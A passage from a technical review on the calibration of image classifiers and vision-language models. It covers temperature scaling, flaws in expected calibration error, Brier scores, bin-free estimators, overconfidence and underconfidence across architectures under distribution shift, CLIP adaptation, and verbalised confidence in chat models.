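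A constant confidence score has the same average on every set of images, including blurred photographs and pure noise. Using that average to estimate accuracy on target data means assuming that accuracy is the same as on the source data.

One way to examine ranking ability, which Valdenegro-Toro describes, is to discard predictions below a confidence threshold and plot the accuracy of the rest as the threshold rises. The curve rises if the scores are useful and stays flat if they are random. If the classifier with scores of 0.95 and 0.55 were right on 95% of the first group and 55% of the second, its overall accuracy would still be 75%. Its AUROC would be 0.77, and keeping only the more confident half would raise accuracy to 95%. Its average confidence would still be 0.75, so the average cannot distinguish this classifier from the two that have no ranking ability.

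### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of an image's logits by one positive number, T, before the softmax:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

The same T applies to every image. Dividing the logits by T changes confidence but not the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. For the fox image with logits 2, 1 and 0, confidence is 0.665 at T = 1, 0.867 at T = 0.5 and 0.506 at T = 2. At T = 0.1 it exceeds 0.9999, and at T = 10 it is 0.367, close to the minimum of 1/3 for three classes.

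Average confidence over many images also falls smoothly as T rises, taking every value between 1 and 1/K (unless some images have two logits tied for largest). So for any accuracy strictly between 1/K and 1, some T makes the signed gap exactly zero, no matter which images the classifier gets wrong. This is how Clarté and colleagues obtained the networks discussed above, which were "calibrated on average" but still had some ECE.

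The usual method, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibrating neural networks, chooses the T with the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled validation images. It does not directly target a zero gap or the lowest ECE. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) plotted cross-entropy and calibration error against T for one network and found that the two were lowest at different temperatures.

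A single temperature also cannot correct both overconfidence in one group of images and underconfidence in another. In the cancellation example, both groups should have a confidence of 0.75. With two classes, every temperature keeps the confidence of images that start at 0.95 above that of images that start at 0.55, so no temperature can bring both groups to 0.75.

For the same reason, temperature scaling leaves the ranking ability of a two-class classifier unchanged. With three or more classes, it can change which of two images has the higher confidence, because confidence then also depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. At T = 1, an image with logits 2, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.881, below the 0.909 of an image with logits 3, 0 and 0. At T = 4, the first image has the higher confidence, at 0.604 compared with 0.514.

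### Comparing models by their confidence

Temperature can change a model's average confidence without changing any of its predictions, so a higher average does not show that one model is more accurate than another. Training can also inflate confidence. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. Late in the training of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, they saw test error fall from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy loss on the test images got worse. Ranking successive versions of a model by confidence, as the handwriting project did, may therefore favour later versions partly because they have trained for longer. The later version of the CIFAR-100 network was more accurate, but the increase in confidence would have exaggerated the improvement.

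Average confidence can still rank models fairly well on some data. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking Across Diverse Test Conditions?*, compared models' average confidence with their true accuracy on shifted test sets. For ImageNet, they used 173 conventional networks and 89 vision-language models, which classify images by matching them to text. They also tested 65 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 45 trained on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides that may show tumours. The table gives the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy on each test set, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It also shows how well the models' accuracy on source data predicted that accuracy ranking.

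| Test set | Average confidence | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (a re-creation of the original test set) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-R (changes of style) | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet sketches | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| ObjectNet | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet, heavily blurred | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| CINIC | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy noise | 0.05 | 0.64 |
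| Camelyon17 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| DomainNet | 0.40 | 0.35 |

On the six ImageNet sets, the mean correlation between average confidence and accuracy is 0.81. If both have roughly bell-shaped distributions, ranking models by average confidence puts about four in five pairs in the right order. Average confidence did better than source accuracy on five of the six sets. A likely reason is that developers seldom choose extreme temperatures, which limits how much the confidence of published models varies for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The models also differ widely in quality, which makes many of the pairs easier to order than two good candidates would be.

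On CIFAR-10, source accuracy was a better guide than average confidence on all three test sets, and average confidence was almost useless under heavy noise. Tu and colleagues warn that a model can be very confident while assigning most images to a single class, so they proposed a measure that also compares the spread of predictions across classes with an estimate of the true class frequencies. On the noisy images, this measure had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, which suggests that much of average confidence's failure there came from models concentrating their predictions in a few classes. On the tissue slides, however, its correlation was only 0.42.

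### Why ECE is itself hard to measure

An operator with labels can compute expected calibration error (ECE) and see calibration errors that cancel out in the average. But ECE misses some miscalibration and shows some that doesn't exist.

Errors can cancel inside a bin, as they do in the overall average. Suppose half the images in a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 have a confidence of 0.91 and the classifier is right on 99% of them, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and it is right on 91%. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to ECE, although confidence is off by 8 points in both halves. Nixon and colleagues warn that a lower ECE may not reflect better calibration because of such cancellation. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) repeats the warning. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) add in *h-calibration* that a classifier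 can have zero error with one set of bins and a large error with another.

The problem is worse for image classifiers because their scores cluster near 1. Nixon and colleagues note that with the usual 10 to 20 equal-width bins, one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE. If nearly all images fall in the top bin, ECE is close to the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it also misses overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out.

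Using more bins of equal width doesn't necessarily improve the estimate of calibration error. In a toy example with nine predictions from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), going from five bins to ten leaves half the bins empty and two with one prediction each. The accuracy of a bin with a single prediction can only be 0 or 1, so the gap between its accuracy and confidence mostly reflects chance.

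An alternative is to give each bin the same number of predictions. In simulations based on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that such bins consistently gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins depended on the number of samples.

Chidambaram and Ge report both kinds of measure for their vision transformer. Before any correction, ECE with equal-width bins was 9.42%, and adaptive calibration error, which puts the same number of predictions in each bin, was 9.44%. Temperature scaling reduced them to 2.59% and 5.46%. The close agreement before scaling suggests that nearly all the errors were in the same direction, in which case the choice of bins makes no difference. After scaling removed most of this shared error, the remaining errors probably went in both directions, so the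 result depended on which ones shared a bin.

The choice of measure can also change which models seem best calibrated. Nixon and colleagues ranked ten networks with the same architecture using many variants of calibration error, and the mean rank correlations between variants were 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.11 to 0.35 on MNIST. But the number of bins doesn't always matter. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), increasing the number from 20 to 50 made little difference to ECE for most methods and didn't change the methods' ranking. Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel of an image, so each bin can hold far more predictions than in ordinary image classification.

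ECE also considers only the probability of the predicted class. Nixon and colleagues object that a doctor may also care about the second most likely disease. This is a serious fault in a general measure of calibration, but not when ECE is used to judge how well average confidence estimates accuracy, because accuracy also depends only on the predicted class.

A more important problem is that ECE pools all classes together. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues reduced ECE from 6.7% to 1.5% with histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin on validation data. But when they computed the error separately for each class and averaged the results, it fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%. Some of the remaining 18.1% is probably sampling noise, because splitting the images among 1,000 classes leaves few in each bin. Any real differences in calibration between classes would make average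 confidence diverge from accuracy when the mix of classes changes.

Sampling noise pushes ECE upwards because the formula uses absolute values. Take a bin of 50 images, all with a confidence of 0.8, from a perfectly calibrated classifier. The standard deviation of the bin's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} = 0.057$$

Over repeated samples, accuracy is sometimes above 0.8 and sometimes below it. These deviations average to zero in the signed gap, but their absolute values average about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4.5 points, even though the true calibration error is zero.

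For a fixed number of images, this noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins. Ten bins of 50 images, all with confidence near 0.8, would give an ECE of about 4.5 points by chance, while the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same 500 images would average about 1.4 points in absolute value. A labelled sample large enough to check average confidence may therefore be too small to measure ECE.

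An estimate of calibration error can miss real errors if it uses few bins and add false ones if it uses many, and no rule for choosing the number of bins fully avoids both problems. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a theorem for squared ECE, which averages the squared error at each confidence level. If scores can take any value in some interval, every estimator has some data distribution on which its average estimate is badly wrong, and more data does not reduce this worst-case error. This is because two images rarely have exactly the same score, so to estimate the share correct at 0.8137, a researcher has to use images with nearby scores and assume that the share changes little between them.

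That assumption is often reasonable, but Chatterjee and Barber construct a case where binning misses the miscalibration. Their hypothetical model alternates many times between being overconfident and underconfident by the same amount across the range of scores. If each bin covers many of these switches, the errors in it nearly cancel and binned ECE is close to zero.

### Diagrams and scoring rules

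A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. Points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. In the cancellation example, the point at 0.95 confidence would lie 20 percentage points below the diagonal, and the point at 0.55 would lie 20 above it. The diagram shows the direction of each calibration error and the confidence at which it occurs, while ECE combines the errors into one number.

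A reliability diagram does not show how many images each point represents, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few images. In a figure comparing two networks, Guo and colleagues placed a histogram of confidence scores above each network's diagram and compared average confidence with accuracy in the histograms. The diagram also depends on the choice of bins, since too few smooth away detail and too many produce spikes. Valdenegro-Toro suggests starting with a number of bins equal to the square root of the number of predictions, but notes that there is no best value.

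Proper scoring rules need no bins at all. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. For confidence, what happened is C, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If c(S) is the share of predictions that are correct at confidence S, the score has two parts:

$$E\big[(S-C)^2\big] = E\big[(S-c(S))^2\big] + E\big[c(S)\,(1-c(S))\big]$$

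The Brier score has two parts. The first is squared ECE. The second is smaller when the confidence scores separate the images into groups that the classifier nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A lower Brier score is better, but it can reflect better calibration, more informative confidence scores or both.

The next table compares four hypothetical classifiers, each of which is right on 75% of 1,000 images. One gives every image the same score, and the other three divide the images into two groups of 500.

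| Classifier | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting errors: 75% right at 0.95 and 75% right at 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| Constant score: 75% right at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| Calibrated and informative: 95% right at 0.95 and 55% right at 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.148 |
| Overconfident but informative: 95% right at 0.99 and 55% right at 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.182 |

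Average confidence is the same for the first three classifiers, while the Brier score ranks them sensibly. But the overconfident classifier has a better Brier score than the one that assigns every image the same confidence, even though its average confidence overstates accuracy by 15 points. Its confidence scores distinguish correct from incorrect predictions well enough to outweigh the miscalibration. A good Brier score therefore doesn't show that average confidence is close to accuracy.

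For the vision transformer, the constant score that had almost eliminated ECE raised the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275 and the cross-entropy loss from 0.65 to 1.45, so a reader could have detected the trick from either metric. Much of the rise in cross-entropy occurred because Chidambaram and Ge had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes, which left the true class with a probability of only about 0.00015 whenever the prediction was wrong.

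They computed these Brier scores by adding up the squared differences for all 1,000 class probabilities. Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, divide that sum by the number of classes. On ImageNet this makes the score 1,000 times smaller, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### Estimating calibration error without bins

Two methods from 2026 estimate calibration error without bins. Both still need labels.

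Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, observe that ordinary ECE uses the same labels twice, first to find each bin's accuracy and then to measure how far confidence is from it. Chance variation in the labels therefore counts as miscalibration. Their method divides the labelled data into five parts, fits a recalibrator (a function that corrects the classifier's scores) on four of them, and applies it to the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been held out once.

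For ordinary ECE, which uses absolute rather than squared errors, only the direction of each correction matters. A prediction with confidence S contributes S − C if the recalibrator lowers its confidence and C − S if the recalibrator raises it, and the estimate is the average of these contributions. In the cancellation example, a recalibrator that lowers the scores of 0.95 and raises those of 0.55 gives an expected contribution of 0.20 from each group, which is the correct ECE. If it wrongly lowered the scores of 0.55 as well, that group's expected contribution would be −0.20 and the two groups would cancel to zero.

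Wrong directions can only reduce the expected total, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true calibration error (apart from the effect of a final step that sets negative totals to zero). The signed gap is the crudest case of this scheme. If a recalibrator lowered every score, the average contribution would equal average confidence minus accuracy.

The method can also split the total into overconfidence and underconfidence. For a two-class classifier, the two parts add up to ECE, and overconfidence minus underconfidence is the signed gap. In the cancellation example, both parts are 0.10, so ECE is 0.20 and the gap is zero.

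Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on the outputs of 176 two-class and 168 multi-class classifiers for tabular data. To know the true calibration error, they drew new labels from probabilities that a separate model had learned from the real ones. For two classes, most methods that used the same labels twice overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value. Ordinary ECE with 15 bins of equal size was about as accurate overall in the two-class tests. In the multi-class tests, which measured calibration error over all class probabilities, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five methods. They caution that miscalibration may follow different patterns in other kinds of data, which include images.

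Chatterjee and Barber instead compare predictions that have nearly the same score. They sort the predictions by score, subtract the score from the outcome for each one, multiply the results for each pair of neighbours, and average the products:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (C_i - S_i)(C_{i+1} - S_{i+1})$$

If the model is calibrated, each difference and each product has an expected value of zero. If it is overconfident by 20 points at some score, both neighbours have an expected difference of −0.20, and their product has an expected value of 0.04. Underconfidence of 20 points also gives 0.04, because both expected differences are then +0.20. Overconfidence at one score therefore cannot cancel underconfidence at a distant one. In the cancellation example, the expected result is about 0.04, the squared ECE, assuming that the scores in each group differ slightly so that they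 can be sorted.

Like V-ECE, the method does not overestimate squared ECE on average, and it underestimates it only slightly unless the error changes direction very often between neighbouring scores. Chatterjee and Barber tested the method on simulated data and on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Across the four models, it came closer to the reference values than binned estimates did. The binned estimates depended heavily on how the number of bins was set, and with one bin for every 20 reviews they remained too high however large the sample was.

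The published method covers two-class predictions, but the same calculation would work for an image classifier's confidence, with "correct" and "wrong" as the two outcomes. It would still need many labels. With 1,000 calibrated predictions near 0.8, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.005, which is about the value a constant error of 7 points would produce.

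## Are image classifiers now overconfident or underconfident?

Some image classifiers are overconfident and others are underconfident, and a network's age isn't enough to tell which. Studies from the late 2010s mostly found overconfidence. Several newer networks are underconfident on images like those in their training data, so their average confidence underestimates their accuracy. A network can switch between overconfidence and underconfidence when the images change or when someone adapts it to a new task.

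### Overconfidence in the networks of the 2010s

In 2017, Guo and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to compare LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. This surprised the researchers because a 2005 study had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks.

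They linked the ResNet's overconfidence to the effect described earlier, in which a network can keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence. Suppose a two-class network is right on all its training images and on 75% of new ones, and has the same confidence on every image. Raising that confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the training loss from 0.105 to 0.001. On new images, the loss rises from 0.65 to 1.73, because each mistake now adds much more to the loss. Accuracy on new images is still 75%, but average confidence is 99.9%.

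This can happen only if a network has enough capacity to fit nearly all its training images. Guo and colleagues varied the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer and the width of a 14-layer ResNet. Expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

Weight decay works against overconfidence by penalising large weights during training, since these produce extreme logits. In the 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as the penalty grew well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Developers who tuned only for accuracy would therefore have used too little weight decay for the best calibration, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier, was also associated with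 worse calibration in a six-layer network. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim that any of these factors caused miscalibration.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) puts the same idea into an inequality:

$$\text{ECE on test images} \le \text{ECE on training images} + \big|\text{ECE on test images} - \text{ECE on training images}\big|$$

This is true of any two numbers, but it separates two possible sources of miscalibration. The network in the example above is almost perfectly calibrated on its training images, where it is always right and almost certain. All its miscalibration comes from the difference between training images and new ones.

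### What happens when the images change

Researchers test ImageNet classifiers under distribution shift with standard collections of images. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur, noise, fog or heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet-A has about 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50, a 50-layer ResNet, misclassified them, which makes the collection especially hard for that model. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

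*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. Accuracy and calibration got worse as severity increased. Temperature scaling on undamaged images gave a low ECE for mild corruption, but ECE rose sharply for severe corruption. Doubling the number of filters did not help at medium or high severity.

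Ensembles held up best among the methods that Ovadia and colleagues compared. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. If one network gives "fox" 0.9 and another gives "badger" 0.7 and "fox" 0.3, their individual confidences average 0.8, but the ensemble gives "fox" only 0.6. Damaged images probably cause more disagreement, so an ensemble's average confidence can fall further than a single network's as accuracy falls.

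### Better calibration in newer designs

By 2021, some of the most accurate image classifiers were also among the best calibrated, notably vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses the sliding filters (convolutions) of a ResNet. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found this when they evaluated 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The calibration of ViT and MLP-Mixer also deteriorated more slowly as image corruption increased.

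The 2017 finding about size held in a weaker form. Within most families, larger models had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary ImageNet images, but on severely corrupted images they were usually better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues also tested whether pretraining (training on a large general collection before the final task) explained the differences between families. They compared versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They concluded that architecture was probably a major factor.

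Later work disputes both parts of this conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found that larger pretrained models and pretraining collections both reduced overconfidence after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). The results may be compatible, because that study measured calibration on shifted data, while the comparison of the three pretraining collections used ordinary ImageNet images. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found differences between training methods that were too large for architecture to explain, and suggested that training data and objectives may matter more.

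### How training can produce underconfidence

Some popular training techniques directly lower confidence. Label smoothing, for example, might replace the target of 1 for the true class with 0.9 and divide the other 0.1 among the remaining classes. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets, so a network that matches these targets exactly outputs 0.9 even for an obvious picture of a fox. If it is right on 98% of such images, it is underconfident by 8 percentage points. It is miscalibrated on its training images too, unlike the overconfident network above.

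Mixup has a similar effect. It blends two training images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% fox and 30% badger has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) attributes the underconfidence of networks trained with mixup to this blending.

Such techniques can correct an overconfident network, but they can also make it underconfident when combined with another method that lowers confidence. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) applied increasing amounts of label smoothing to ensembles on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened, especially at smoothing values of 0.2 or more, because ensembling had already lowered confidence.

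*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that ImageNet networks were mostly underconfident. The mean ECE was 15.3% for its ResNets and 16.5% for its ConvNeXt models, a newer convolutional design, but only 4.4% for its vision transformers. Its ResNet-50 was "highly underconfident", whereas the 2017 results would suggest that a ResNet is overconfident. Architecture alone can't explain this difference, so the training recipe must matter a great deal, and anyone who downloads a ResNet-50 needs to know which version it is.

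One network can also be overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) examined ImageNet classes separately. A Swin transformer was underconfident on 86% of classes, by 11.6 points on average, and overconfident on the rest, by an average of 9.2 points. A ViT was underconfident on 48% of classes, by 4.2 points, and overconfident on 52%, by 7.4 points. Averaged over all classes, the Swin model was about 9 points underconfident and the ViT about 2 points overconfident. The ViT's overall figure is smaller partly because its overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, so a different mix of classes could change it.

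### ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of older and newer networks. It compares three established models, ResNet-50, ViT and Swin, with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The paper tests all six models on ordinary ImageNet images, 95 versions of ImageNet-C (19 corruptions at five severities), ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. It measures ECE with 15 bins of equal size and fits every correction on a separate tenth of the ordinary ImageNet validation images.

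On ordinary images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while ViT classified 81.8% correctly, with an ECE of 0.038. Reliability diagrams showed that the newer models' miscalibration was mainly underconfidence. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021.

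Under corruption, the older models became less accurate and worse calibrated, as in 2019. The newer models also lost accuracy, but their ECE fell. Hekler and colleagues' explanation is that corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which makes an overconfident model worse but moves an underconfident one towards calibration. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer models and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, the older models' calibration became much worse, while the newer models' ECE stayed fairly stable and ConvNeXt even remained underconfident.

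ECE can fall even when average confidence tracks accuracy poorly. Suppose corruption reduces an underconfident model's accuracy from 86% to 70% and its average confidence from 77% to 67%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 3, but accuracy falls by 16 points and average confidence by only 10, so an operator watching the average would underestimate the decline. If the newer models were underconfident in every bin both before and after the move to ImageNet-V2, the published changes in ECE imply that their average confidence fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points less than their accuracy. This inference suggests that the newer models' average confidence can be a better estimate of accuracy on shifted images without being a much better measure of how accuracy changes.

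The same reasoning explains why recalibration can make calibration worse. Temperature scaling on ordinary images raises an underconfident model's confidence to match its accuracy on those images. When corruption then lowers accuracy faster than confidence, the model no longer has the underconfidence that would have offset the difference. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no correction. All the other corrections tested also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels, and correction worsened it even on ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt still benefited on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A. Corrections continued to help ResNet-50 and ViT on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A, and made almost no difference to Swin.

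Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data and training techniques as possible causes of the newer models' underconfidence. They did not establish which is responsible, and note that separating them would require many large training runs. The amount of pretraining data alone is an unlikely explanation, because their ViT was also pretrained on a dataset with about 21,000 classes and behaved like the older group.

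### What the figures imply for average confidence

The study does not list average confidence, but a model's average confidence cannot differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE. ViT's average confidence must therefore be within 3.8 points of its 81.8% accuracy, and ConvNeXt's within 9.4 points of its 86.2% accuracy. These ranges are inferred from rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence, raw scores | Average confidence, after temperature scaling |
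|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.8% | 78.0–85.6% | 79.7–83.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 76.8–95.6% | 84.6–87.8% |

If ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 76.8%, the bottom of its range. The reliability diagrams suggest this, though a few slightly overconfident bins would raise the figure. ViT's average is at least 78.0%, whatever the direction of its calibration errors. Someone who picked the model with the higher average would then choose ViT, whose accuracy is 4.4 points lower.

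After temperature scaling, the ranges no longer overlap and the more accurate model has the higher average confidence. Temperature scaling only helps on images like the labelled ones used to fit it. It made EVA's calibration worse on badly corrupted images.

### Medical and satellite images

Hekler and colleagues then tested whether the ImageNet pattern held for medical images. They fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on collections of 780 breast ultrasound images, about 5,600 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. These tasks have two to seven classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four collections. ViT was better calibrated than ConvNeXt on ImageNet, so choosing between them on that basis would have meant picking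 the worse network for these tasks.

The researchers also applied 15 corruptions to the skin images, including some that imitate clinical problems, such as black corners or writing on the picture. Under this shift the older pattern returned, and ECE rose along with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's calibration deteriorated least, while ConvNeXt kept the lowest ECE overall. Since the architectures were the same as before, Hekler and colleagues concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, especially from extensive pretraining on similar pictures. A hospital that fine-tunes ConvNeXt on its own scans therefore cannot count on the model's behaviour on ImageNet.

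Satellite images give a more extreme example. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained networks with a small classifier trained on top of each. At a middle level of artificial cloud cover, the mean ECE was 0.400 for networks pretrained on satellite images and 0.241 for general-purpose ones. Temperature scaling on clear images did not reduce these errors, which were then 0.403 and 0.251. If most of that error is overconfidence, average confidence on cloudy images would overstate accuracy by tens of percentage points. The study did not fine-tune the large networks and leaves open whether doing so would help.

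### Models that match images to text

CLIP and similar models can classify images without training on the particular classes. CLIP turns the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a fox", into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the image's list is to each phrase's. It then multiplies the similarities by a fixed number and applies the softmax.

The multiplier largely determines confidence. Suppose the similarities are 0.30 for fox, 0.28 for badger and 0.25 for cat. With a multiplier of 100, confidence in "fox" is 0.88. With no multiplier it is 0.34, barely above the minimum of one third for three classes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that raw similarities produce nearly uniform probabilities, and warns that nobody can choose the right multiplier for new data without labels from that data. A multiplier that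 suits one model may also fail for another. *Language as a Label* (2025), which classified everyday postures, found that a shared temperature suited two CLIP-type models better than SigLIP, whose training does not make the candidate phrases compete.

Studies disagree about whether CLIP is overconfident on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reported an ECE of 1.96%, the lowest of six model families. But *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* found CLIP models overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, while conventionally trained models were slightly underconfident. "CLIP" covers many models with different training data, so none of these results establishes whether a particular one is overconfident.

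Adapting CLIP often changes its calibration more than its accuracy. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) evaluated test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model's predictions using the unlabelled images it receives in use. The table compares unadapted CLIP with two such methods, TPT and TPS. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, in per cent.

| Version | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet sketches |
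|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.8 / 8.3 | 60.9 / 3.1 | 74.0 / 3.5 | 46.1 / 4.9 |
| CLIP with TPT | 52.0 / 16.7 | 62.7 / 11.6 | 76.5 / 4.4 | 48.0 / 15.6 |
| CLIP with TPS | 58.3 / 34.3 | 64.3 / 28.5 | 79.4 / 16.3 | 50.9 / 34.8 |

On the sketches, unadapted CLIP's average confidence is at most 51.0%. TPS raised accuracy by 4.8 points. If the adapted model is overconfident wherever it is miscalibrated, its average confidence is about 85.7%, at least 34 points higher than before. That assumption is plausible because several adaptation methods made another CLIP network's predicted probabilities more concentrated. An operator who judged such a method by the rise in average confidence would be right that accuracy had improved, but would greatly overestimate the gain.

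Prompt tuning, another kind of adaptation, replaces the wording around the class name with numbers learned from a few labelled images. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) studied seven such methods on 11 datasets, with 16 labelled images per class. The tuned models were underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. On a test set with both kinds of class, these errors could cancel, keeping average confidence close to accuracy until the proportion of new classes changed.

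### Confidence stated in words

Chat models that accept images can classify a photograph and give a confidence, for example "badger, 90%". The model generates this number as text rather than taking it from a softmax over a list of classes, but people can average it and compare it with accuracy in the same way.

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues tested ten models on university-level questions about images (MMMU-Pro), questions about videos, factual questions about images (Visual SimpleQA), and mathematics problems with diagrams (MathVista and MathVision). They asked each model to reason before answering and calculated ECE with ten bins. Most of the tasks require visual reasoning, so the results do not directly show how the models would perform as plain image classifiers. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE.

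| Model | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 / 0.047 | 73.6 / 0.085 | 56.0 / 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 / 0.174 | 66.5 / 0.069 | 52.4 / 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4 / 0.245 | 70.6 / 0.145 | 51.0 / 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 / 0.321 | 67.1 / 0.275 | 43.0 / 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8 / 0.392 | 49.6 / 0.371 | 40.8 / 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7 / 0.496 | 32.2 / 0.252 | 24.9 / 0.660 |

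OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the two models that could use images within their reasoning, were generally the best calibrated. Most of the others were heavily overconfident. Assuming GPT-4.1 was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence was about 97% on both MMMU-Pro and MathVision, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision. Xuan and colleagues also gave the models the same information as either a picture or text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had an ECE of 0.467 with pictures and 0.284 with text. Most other models were also better calibrated with text, but o3 was slightly better calibrated with pictures.

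*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that calibration still differed widely between models on multiple-choice questions about images. The commercial models tested had an ECE of about 0.04 to 0.05, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B had an ECE of 0.38 and gave many of its wrong answers the highest confidence.

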